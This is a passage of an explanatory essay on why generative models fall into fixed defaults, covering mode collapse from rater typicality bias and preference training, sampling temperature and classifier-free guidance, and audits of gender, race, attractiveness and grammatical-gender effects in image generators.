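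Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the requests people actually make. By the formula, rewriting would help if it made the marking rates equal, for instance by removing gender from every engineer caption. Women would then appear in 25% of the pictures whose captions just say "engineer". This would remove the distortion from omission but keep any imbalance in the pictures themselves.

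Unlike people, many machine captioners describe everything, but they may still mark some groups more often than others. Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a caption for each of the 200 million people in their dataset. Of the four captions they print, two use "a woman" and two use "person", including one for somebody in a white robe and headscarf of the kind Gulf men traditionally wear. Four captions are too few to establish a pattern, but the same count over the whole dataset would show whether machine captioners have picked up the human habit of leaving out what is expected.

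If a captioner stated every attribute every time, all the marking rates would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. The training data would contain no plain "engineer" for a model to learn a default from. The default would have to come from elsewhere, such as a language model that adds details to a short prompt before the image model receives it.

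## How training and sampling turn a tendency into a fixed default

Suppose that characters drink coffee in 70% of the café scenes in a model's training text and tea in the other 30%. A user asks for a café scene and doesn't mention drinks. If the model reproduced the proportions in its data, about 30 of every 100 scenes would have tea in them, but in practice the number can be close to zero. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. (The "mode" in statistics is the most frequent value.)

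Pretraining, the first stage of training, is not an obvious cause of fixed defaults. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one), and it scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. A 70/30 pattern in the text should therefore become roughly a 70/30 split in the model's probabilities.

The base model this stage produces can come fairly close to a requested split in simple cases. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told three small base models to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and called each one 200 times. The shares were off by 3, 8 and 15 percentage points. With five options of unequal probability, the base models did much worse, misallocating at least 30% of their answers.

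### Raising probabilities to a power

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

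Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer and r_true is how good the answer really is. π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives the whole answer, which stands in for how conventional the text is. The weight α is the strength of the raters' bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request. "Typical" here means likely as text, which is not what Rosch's ratings measured.

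RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

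The noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer. If the answers are equally good, the r_true term cancels too, and training just raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 1. With unbiased raters, α is 0 and γ is 1, so training leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. For the café scenes, 0.7³ is 0.343 and 0.3³ is 0.027, so coffee's share rises to 0.343 ÷ 0.370, or about 93%, and tea's falls to 7%. With an exponent of 5, coffee reaches 99%. A 55/45 split changes less, becoming 65/35 with an exponent of 3. When there are many options, a modest lead can become a majority. With the same exponent of 3, one option at 19% among nine others at 9% each rises to 51%.

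The exponent also compounds the effect of omission in training data. In an earlier invented example, value B made up 40% of all cases but 75% of those in which writers left the attribute unmentioned. Cubing the probabilities and renormalizing them raises that 75% to 96%. A value found in a minority of real cases can thus fill almost every output, because omission makes it the majority among unmentioned cases and sharpening enlarges that majority.

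However, the exponent applies to whole answers rather than to individual attributes, so counting how often each value occurs is not always enough to predict the default. Suppose the base model has seven possible coffee scenes, each with a probability of 10%, and one tea scene with a probability of 30%. Coffee is the more common drink, at 70%, but the tea scene is the most likely single text, and an exponent of 3 would put tea in 79% of the outputs.

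### How large the raters' bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

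They also tested four other sets of preference data with five smaller base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. However, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one of these sets. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good judgement.

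The estimate also doesn't fit directly into the exponent formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the weight on the whole answer would be a hundredth of the fitted value, or about 0.006. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, which would turn a 70/30 split into 71/29. So the ratings are good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to cause collapse by itself.

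### Variety lost before the raters' turn

Much of the variety is lost during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers normally do this before preference training, the stage where biased raters would have their effect, so rater bias is probably not the main cause of the loss.

In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, about 70% of the loss in diversity came before preference training. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4% and the fine-tuned version 20.8%. DPO, a preference-training method, then roughly halved the score to 10.8%.

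In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of another open model, Olmo 3, through post-training from the same base model. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
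|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning and answers of only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on material from more sources. This restored some of the lost variety, but DPO then removed it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the method. The two teacher models had also been through such training, so Think may have inherited a collapse in variety that began elsewhere, possibly with raters.

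Developers who compare answers one at a time would miss this collapse and see only an improvement. On a story-writing task, Think's stories used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model's but were more alike in meaning. A judging model preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Jang and colleagues found that a third model, OLMo-2, became less accurate at every stage of training. Its average error on stated distributions like the 70/30 one was 24 points for the base model, 32 after fine-tuning, 41 after DPO and 44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures can't show what DPO would have done on its own. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of pretraining, mostly code, was off by 17 points, compared with 20 for its base and 54 for the instruction-tuned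 version. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, also got worse after tuning.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary less than the data they should match and others vary more, and that fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to the data.

### A small preference under a strong objective

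The second explanation is that the training objective can turn a small difference in reward into a strong preference. By the solution above, training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δr ÷ β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If the base model is evenly split, the reward difference is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds become 148 to 1. The odds are the same whether the reward difference comes from conventional wording or from a slight majority of raters who prefer coffee.

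*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested one-sided training without relying on raters' preference for familiar text. The researchers trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as a more individualist one and a more collectivist one. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after seeing only a small fraction of the training data. This happened even when the base model had leaned the other way, and it extended to topics left out of the training. RLHF and DPO also shifted models towards the trained side.

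This shows that one-sided training can cause collapse, though the training signal was much more uniform than real preference data. Dierking and colleagues also found that the models got worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. Users can usually override a default by stating what they want, but heavy training in one direction seems to make this less effective.

Theorists disagree about the role of the KL penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the objective's optimal solution is concentrated on a few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing average reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a penalty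 and that adding one preserved some of it. These positions are compatible if the penalty helps but developers set it too low. RL-Zero's 93% is hard to reconcile with any claim that reinforcement learning alone must cause collapse.

No experiment has yet trained one base model twice by the same method, once on ordinary preferences and once on pairs of equally conventional texts. So far, the evidence suggests that raters' bias contributes to fixed defaults, and that narrow example answers and one-sided rewards can cause them even without that bias.

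### Choosing each output

A trained model produces only probabilities. Software then draws each token at random from them, and the settings for that draw are a third possible cause of a fixed default. The main setting is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of one third has the same effect on a single choice as an exponent of 3. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely options that together reach some total, such as 90%. If training has already raised the probability of coffee to 93%, a 90% cut-off removes tea altogether.

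These settings can complete a collapse onto one answer, but they don't explain most of it. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1. For every distribution they requested except "always give this answer", it gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time, it answered A 200 times out of 200. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so its answer depended on the instruction and not just on a bias towards one letter.

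On some of these tasks, the top option's log-probability was 14 higher than the runner-up's, or odds of over a million to one. Recovering a 70/30 split from that would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. There are exceptions to the general pattern. For example, instruction tuning brought Llama 3.1 8B to within 2 points of the 70/30 target, closer than its base model, although it made the model worse on average.

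Asking a model to pick at random doesn't help much either. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It picked 37 about half the time when told not to pick 42.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on seven newer models that accept both text and images in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They wrote 200 tasks with equivalent options, half of them using pictures, and asked each model to choose at random 50 times per task at a temperature of 1. They scored the answers by normalized entropy, the 0-to-1 measure of variety also used in GRADE. Scores on the English text tasks ranged from 0.11 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.78 (Kimi K2.5), and all seven models scored lower on the picture tasks.

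Scores also depended on the language of the request. On picture tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.67 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07 in English and 0.47 in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, so these scores reflect the models' immediate choices rather than the best they could do with a random number generator.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

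When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the distribution instead of drawing from it, the model answered 70% and 30%. That is not very impressive, since the prompt gave those percentages. Their test on opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

The researchers took 100 questions from American surveys and, following the usual method of simulating a survey, had GPT-4o answer each one in the role of 100 different people. When they repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations gave the same answer every time. To match the real survey's totals, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer cut that error to 22%. The model had evidently kept information about how opinions vary that its individual answers didn't reflect.

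Zhang and colleagues use this gap in a remedy they call *verbalized sampling*. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The most likely response to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most likely response to a request for five is a varied list, so even a collapsed model produces some variety. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct requests. On the Tulu poems, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with a quarter for direct requests.

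Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at all. The average variety scores across models, in per cent, were:

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for nearly 90% of the improvement on jokes and about 60% on stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no advantage over asking for all possible answers. With room for 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when given a plain request and 87% when asked for probabilities.

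The stated probabilities are not a reliable record of the world, either. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, so they carry that text's reporting bias. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probabilities that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. The answers varied more between models than between travellers. Each model's favourites were stable across repeats, but Llama models of different sizes rarely agreed on the top five.

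### Guidance in image models

In image generation, a sampling setting has a much larger role. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, estimating at each step which part of the image is noise. With *classifier-free guidance*, it makes two estimates per step, one using the prompt and one using a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

estimate used = blank + w × (prompted − blank)

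At a guidance scale w of 1, this equals the prompted estimate. Higher values strengthen the prompt's influence, so the pictures match the prompt better and contain fewer malformations, but they also become more alike. The usual setting is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2. In a small artificial example, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows guidance removing outliers and crowding the samples into the centre of the data. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the scale from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two measures of variety fell.

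*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as approximately sampling pictures in proportion to

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

Guidance resembles the exponent for text, but the power applies to how strongly a picture suggests the prompt rather than to how common the picture is. It therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures for this prompt from pictures in general.

Suppose 70% of a model's unguided pictures for some occupation show men, and ignore every other difference between the pictures. If half of its blank-prompt pictures of people show men, a guidance scale of 3 raises the occupation's share to 93%, as in the café example. If 80% of the blank-prompt pictures show men, the same scale *lowers* the occupation's share to 44%, because its unguided pictures show women more often than the blank-prompt pictures do. Rosch and Mervis found that contrast with neighbouring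 categories also affects what people judge to be typical.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real prompts in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generating faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, changing only the scale moved the share of women in an average occupation by 15.9 percentage points. At the most unequal scale, the more common gender made up about 94% of the pictures on average. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification at a single scale, so guidance may explain part of the amplification that training captions did not. Guidance may also contribute to the low variety of newer image models in GRADE, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the models' other differences.

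Across four wordings of the prompt, guidance on FLUX.2 strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of cases for occupations with mostly men, but in only 40% for those with mostly women. Stronger guidance raised the share of women only if they already appeared in at least about 63% of an occupation's pictures at low guidance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the blank prompt, which produces more women than men, so subtracting it pushes the result towards men. When they shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the threshold fell to 50%.

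In FLUX.2, a blank prompt apparently leans toward women, whereas general markedness would predict that the male default is strongest there. Part of the model's male default for occupations comes from the arithmetic that amplifies the prompt.

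## What image models draw when a person is not described

The first audits of image generators seemed to show that models fill gaps with unmarked values. According to Balestrio, Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that requests naming only an occupation or character trait produced pictures that exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities. The same year, Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's "person" resembled a light-skinned Western man and least resembled non-binary people and people from outside the West. Audits of newer models fit the theory less well.

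### Four ways to ask for a person

In early 2026, Balestrio sent four requests to two image models. The requests were "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each was sent 400 times to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and 400 times to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestrio left the settings that affect content at their defaults and analysed all 3,200 pictures.

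| Request | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Mean age, GPT | Mean age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

The people Gemini drew were 93.7% women, while GPT drew mostly men except when asked for "someone". With 400 pictures per request, chance would rarely shift a figure by more than five percentage points, so the differences between GPT's four rows are real.

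Race hardly varied. The labelling software classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's pictures and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's. Children and old people were also rare in both sets.

### Reading gender and race from a face

The labels came from DeepFace, a program that estimates age and assigns each face one of two genders and one of a few racial categories. Its labels are only estimates of how a viewer would perceive the person, and Balestrio reports no check of them against human judgements.

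Errors in the gender labels probably don't matter much. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar program, FairFace, on 250 generated people, and its labels matched human ones 93.2% of the time. An error rate of about 7% could account for all the men in Gemini's pictures, but it could not make an even mix look 93.7% female.

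The racial labels are less certain, because a program that must choose one category may call a light-skinned Lebanese or Mexican person white. Balestrio's separate measurement of skin tone gives some idea of the range of skin tones that the label "white" covers. The procedure first evened out the lighting, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. It then located the face and removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to standard skin-tone scales.

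For "a person", 94% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun. Only 28% of Gemini's faces did, and more than half were in the third type. On the ten-point Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, GPT's faces averaged 3.5 and Gemini's 5.1. So Gemini drew noticeably darker skin than GPT, even though DeepFace classified nearly everyone in both sets as white. Some of the people it classified as white in Gemini's images might look Latin American or Middle Eastern to a human viewer.

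Makeup and lighting may have distorted the skin-tone measurements. Women measured darker than men in both models' images, and Balestrio noticed that the women often wore blush or other warm-toned makeup, which the procedure would count as skin. A background with nothing white in it, such as a sunset, could also make the lighting correction inaccurate.

### White in both models, male in one

The first two predictions hold for the racial labels. Both models supplied whiteness, the value that scholars of race describe as unmarked, and they supplied it more often than it occurs. About three fifths of humanity lives in Asia, but only 0.2% of the people in these pictures were labelled Asian. Even in the United States, roughly 60% of people are white and not Hispanic, far below 96%.

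However, frequency could produce the same result. LAION has about four white people to one Black person. If training cubed that ratio, as in the earlier café example, the result would be 64 to 1. The ratio in GPT's pictures was 41 to 1. The exponent is invented and neither company publishes its training data, but the calculation shows that output could be overwhelmingly white even if white people's race went unmentioned no more often than other people's.

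The results for gender contradict a simple account of markedness. If male is the unmarked value for people in general, all eight combinations of model and request should have produced mostly men, but five produced mostly women. The general theory also doesn't explain why "someone" should produce more women than its near-synonym "an individual".

Local markedness could fit any of these results if female were the unmarked value for "someone". To test that, researchers would need to count how often captions with each word mention gender and compare the counts with the pictures. Typicality has the same problem, since Balestrio did not ask people whom they picture when they read each phrase.

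As for the second prediction, one company's model drew a higher proportion of men than there is in reality, and the other's drew a higher proportion of women. Sharpening in training can explain why a lean becomes extreme, but not why the two models lean in opposite directions.

### What explains the difference

Word associations are the best-supported explanation, because only the word changed between requests. In the table, the four requests fall in the same order for GPT and Gemini, with "a human being" producing the most men and "someone" the fewest, although Balestrio treats wording as important for GPT and negligible for Gemini. Some neighbouring figures for Gemini are too close to separate from chance, but in both models "a human being" and "an individual" clearly produced more men than "a person" and "someone". The two models seem to have learned similar associations for these words,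 even though their overall leanings are very different.

The associations need not be strong. With an exponent of 3, a model whose base probability of drawing a man was 83% for "a human being" and 42% for "someone" would draw men about 99% and 27% of the time, roughly as GPT did. The source of the associations is unknown.

To explain the overall leanings, Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in the training data, while GPT's pictures may reflect its data more closely. Developers do sometimes diversify outputs deliberately, but the study contains no evidence for this explanation, since it examined only the finished products. None of the 1,600 pictures showed a Black person, which counts somewhat against the explanation, because a general effort to diversify people would presumably have produced at least one.

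A third possibility is that the models imitate stock photography and advertising, with their young adults, flattering light and makeup. The pictures fit that description, and Balestrio cites a study of web image searches in which general queries about people mostly returned light-skinned and fairly young faces. But nobody compared the generated people with stock photographs. All four requests also included the word "photorealistic", which describes paintings and computer graphics more often than photographs. The study can't show what the models would have drawn without it.

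### Better-looking than real people

A larger audit gives stronger evidence that models have learned conventions of polished imagery. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, for people such as "a Korean female lawyer", without mentioning looks. They had 550 American adults rate the attractiveness of 760 generated faces and 614 photographs of real people on a seven-point scale, with hair, clothes and background cropped out.

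The raters gave the photographs an average attractiveness score of 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher on average, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. This held for both male and female faces and in each of six racial and ethnic groups.

This is a problem for the first prediction. Writers often mention that somebody is beautiful but seldom that somebody is average-looking, which would make ordinary looks the unmarked value. Frequency also predicts ordinary faces. Alvero and colleagues suggest that developers cause the effect by filtering training images and tuning models towards pictures users find appealing, although their audit can't separate the effects of these two steps.

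Typicality might contribute indirectly. Psychologists have found that averaging many faces produces a composite that looks more attractive than most of the originals, so a model that drew near-average faces would produce attractive people even without a bias toward beauty. But the generated faces, taken together, varied more in software-scored attractiveness than the photographs did, which averaging alone would not produce.

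The study also shows that automatic scores can mislead. On average, three programs that estimate attractiveness found no gap between photographs and images from Nano Banana 2, but human raters found a clear one. Across successive versions of the generator Midjourney, the gap shrank in the programs' scores but grew in the human ratings.

### People at work and in trouble

A request for a person doing something brings in expectations about the activity as well as about people. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT Image 1.5 and a later Gemini image model, on emergency scenes that gave no demographic details. It reports that, across the models, the person in danger and the nearest bystander were both usually men. Because these results combine all seven models, it is unclear whether the female default of the earlier Gemini model still applies to emergency scenes in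 the later one.

Pictures of occupations can help distinguish a general male default from local defaults that vary by occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each combination. Men made up 76.4% of the people overall and 57.6% of those in historically female occupations. Typicality, local markedness and frequency would all predict mostly women in those occupations, so this result favours the general version of the first prediction.

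Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found a different pattern when they tested five generators from 2024 or earlier on 151 occupations. When prompted in English, the models drew women in 72% of pictures for health care and social services, 56% for office work and 14% for construction and maintenance. Typicality predicts this pattern. The studies used different occupations and different models, so either could explain the disagreement.

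Their results also conflict on the second prediction. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women appeared 20 to 46 percentage points less often, on average, than in the American workforce. Klassert and colleagues compared their results with German employment statistics and found no general exaggeration. For technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models drew a larger share of women than those jobs have. Newer models were not consistently less skewed. Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer version 3.

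In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied many kinds of stereotypes beyond jobs, including the association of athletic ability with Black people. They wrote one scene for each of 4,705 recorded stereotypes, leaving the relevant attribute unstated, and found that the generator Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in about a third of them. They kept 1,831 scenes for further tests. When the request described a bride and groom at an open-air wedding without mentioning race, all four models they tried drew a white couple, including the recent commercial models GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

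One AI model, used as a judge, labelled 52.5% of Qwen-Image's pictures of the selected scenes as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing its opposite. A second judge gave 37.0% and 3.5%, mainly because it labelled more pictures as showing neither. The two judges chose opposite attributes for fewer than 1% of the pictures. Labelling errors are therefore fairly unlikely to change the direction of a default, but its measured size depends on how often the judge labels a picture as neither. Dai and colleagues selected the scenes for their defaults, so none of these percentages is a general rate.

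Explicit requests did not always override the defaults. When all three of Qwen-Image's pictures for an open request showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every picture sampled. A strong default can therefore affect the picture even when the request is explicit, whereas a human hearer would drop the assumption.

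### A car for nobody in particular

Defaults about people can also show up in pictures with no people in them. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on eight everyday objects, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. For each object, one request named only the object and nine others added an intended user, as in "car for women" or "car for elderly". Each model drew 20 pictures per request, for a total of 8,000, and GPT-4o recorded attributes such as colour, shape and background.

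They then measured how far naming a group changed the pictures. For each attribute, they compared how often each value occurred with and without the group, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two sets of pictures have the same mix of values and 1 when they have no values in common. The averages over all models and objects were:

| Age | | Ethnicity | | Gender | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
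| Middle-aged | 0.222 | White | 0.234 | Men | 0.266 |
| Young adults | 0.270 | Asian | 0.269 | Women | 0.295 |
| Elderly | 0.302 | Black | 0.284 | | |
| | | Latinx | 0.291 | | |

This is close to a direct test of markedness. If a model already defaults to a white user, adding "for white people" should change the pictures little, and it did change them less than naming any other ethnic group. The result for men is weaker. In four models, pictures for men were closer to the unspecified ones than pictures for women were, but in FLUX.2 Pro the pictures for women were closer. Men were the closest of all nine groups only in Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL.

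The differences between groups are also small compared with the overall level. Some of that level is noise, because two sets of 20 pictures from the same request rarely have exactly the same mix. About a quarter of the comparisons did not pass a strict test for a difference from chance. The rest reflect real changes, even for the groups closest to the default, so these models respond differently to "a sofa" and "a sofa for white people".

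When a request named a group, the models often drew a stereotype. They tended to draw black sedans for men and small or pink cars for women. In 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, all 20 pictures shared the same value of an attribute. Requests that named men also produced a stereotype, even though male is supposedly the unmarked value.

The default age depends on what is being drawn. In Balestrio's results, people of unspecified age were mostly in their twenties and thirties, while objects for users of unspecified age most resembled those for middle-aged users. This difference is consistent with local markedness, but also with the fact that middle-aged people buy many cars and sofas.

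### Masculine nouns in other languages

German requests can show how a model handles the generic masculine, because a German user has to choose between the masculine *Buchhalter* and the feminine *Buchhalterin*, while the English "accountant" has no grammatical gender. If a model treats *Buchhalter* as fully generic, it should draw about the same mix of men and women as it does for "accountant". If it takes *Buchhalter* to mean a male accountant, it should draw only men.

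Friedrich and colleagues built a collection of 3,630 requests, called MAGBIG, for comparisons of this kind. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The first, French, German, Italian and Spanish have masculine and feminine nouns for people. Native speakers corrected the translations. The German requests for a picture of an accountant's face took four forms:

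| Form | German wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *eines Buchhalters* | of an accountant |
| Feminine | *einer Buchhalterin* | of a female accountant |
| Gender star | *eine\*r Buchhalter\*in* | of an accountant of any gender |
| Indirect | *einer Person, die Finanzen für andere als Beruf verwaltet* | of a person who manages finances for others as a profession |

Five models each made 100 faces per request, more than 1.8 million pictures in total. Friedrich and colleagues calculated how far the share of one gender was from 50% for each occupation, then averaged these distances. The distances ignore direction, so they measure stereotyping rather than a male default. A model that drew only men for half the occupations and only women for the other half would get the maximum score of 50 points, despite drawing equal numbers of men and women overall.

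All five models were far from an even gender split in most of the languages. The size of the imbalance did not clearly depend on grammar. English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese have no generic masculine occupation nouns, but requests in those languages also produced strong stereotypes. In the model MultiFusion, the imbalance was much greater in Spanish than in French, although both use the generic masculine.

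For MultiFusion and another model, AltDiffusion, the researchers also measured whether the images for each occupation leaned towards men or women. In most languages, more occupations came out mostly male than mostly female. But the average deviation from an even split, with direction included, was nearly always close to zero, because female-dominated occupations cancelled out male-dominated ones. If masculine nouns had produced only men, the average would have been 50 points towards men. So these models did not treat the masculine form as meaning "male".

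The form still had some effect. With the same random starting point, MultiFusion drew almost identical pictures for English "doctor" and German *Doktor*, except that the person's apparent gender changed. By Klassert and colleagues' rough figures, men made up about 70% of the people Playground v2.5 drew for English occupation nouns and more than 80% for masculine German ones. Stable Diffusion 3 also drew more than 80% men for the German nouns.

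### Neutral wording

Indirect requests reduced stereotyping in most cases. In AltDiffusion they did so even in English, Japanese and Korean, where there was no masculine noun to remove, so removing the masculine noun does not fully explain the reduction. Describing the work also seems to change the images in other ways. Friedrich and colleagues found that it tended to produce people busy with a task instead of close-up portraits, and that the models needed more attempts to produce 100 visible faces.

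The gender star brought slightly less stereotyping than the other German forms, but it did not work as a neutral form. Using it could change the person pictured from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. The likely reason is how the software splits words. It divided *Jurist\*in* ("lawyer") into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The feminine *Juristin* has the same stem and ending. Since the star was probably rare in the training data, the starred form would work much like the feminine word.

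A model can produce an even split of men and women without correctly interpreting neutral wording. MultiFusion was not trained on Japanese or Arabic, and its results in those languages were close to random. Many of its pictures also had little to do with the requested occupation.

The language of a request can also affect the race of the people drawn. When Klassert and colleagues switched their requests from English to German, the share of faces classified as white rose from 68% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 70% to 81% in Midjourney v6.1. It rose less in two other models and fell slightly in Playground. A model may treat a request in German as evidence that the person is in Germany, just as Maidu hearers take their word for "human being" to mean a Maidu person.

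### When grammar and stereotype conflict

Some nouns have a fixed grammatical gender whoever they refer to. The French word for a sentry, *une sentinelle*, is feminine even when the sentry is a man. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, collected 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, 40 each in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. They generated 28,800 pictures with three models, using translations into English and Chinese for comparison. The table shows the average share of men, leaving out pictures with no clear gender:

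| Nouns | In the original language | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatically masculine, stereotypically female | 73% | 22% | 32% |
| Grammatically feminine, stereotypically male | 62% | 65% | 80% |

Masculine nouns raised the share of men by 51 percentage points compared with English. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 points compared with English, but by 18 compared with Chinese. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have done more to reduce bias in English, which would hide part of the effect, though they did not test this. The models also differed, with DALL-E 3 drawing far fewer women for feminine German nouns than for their English translations.

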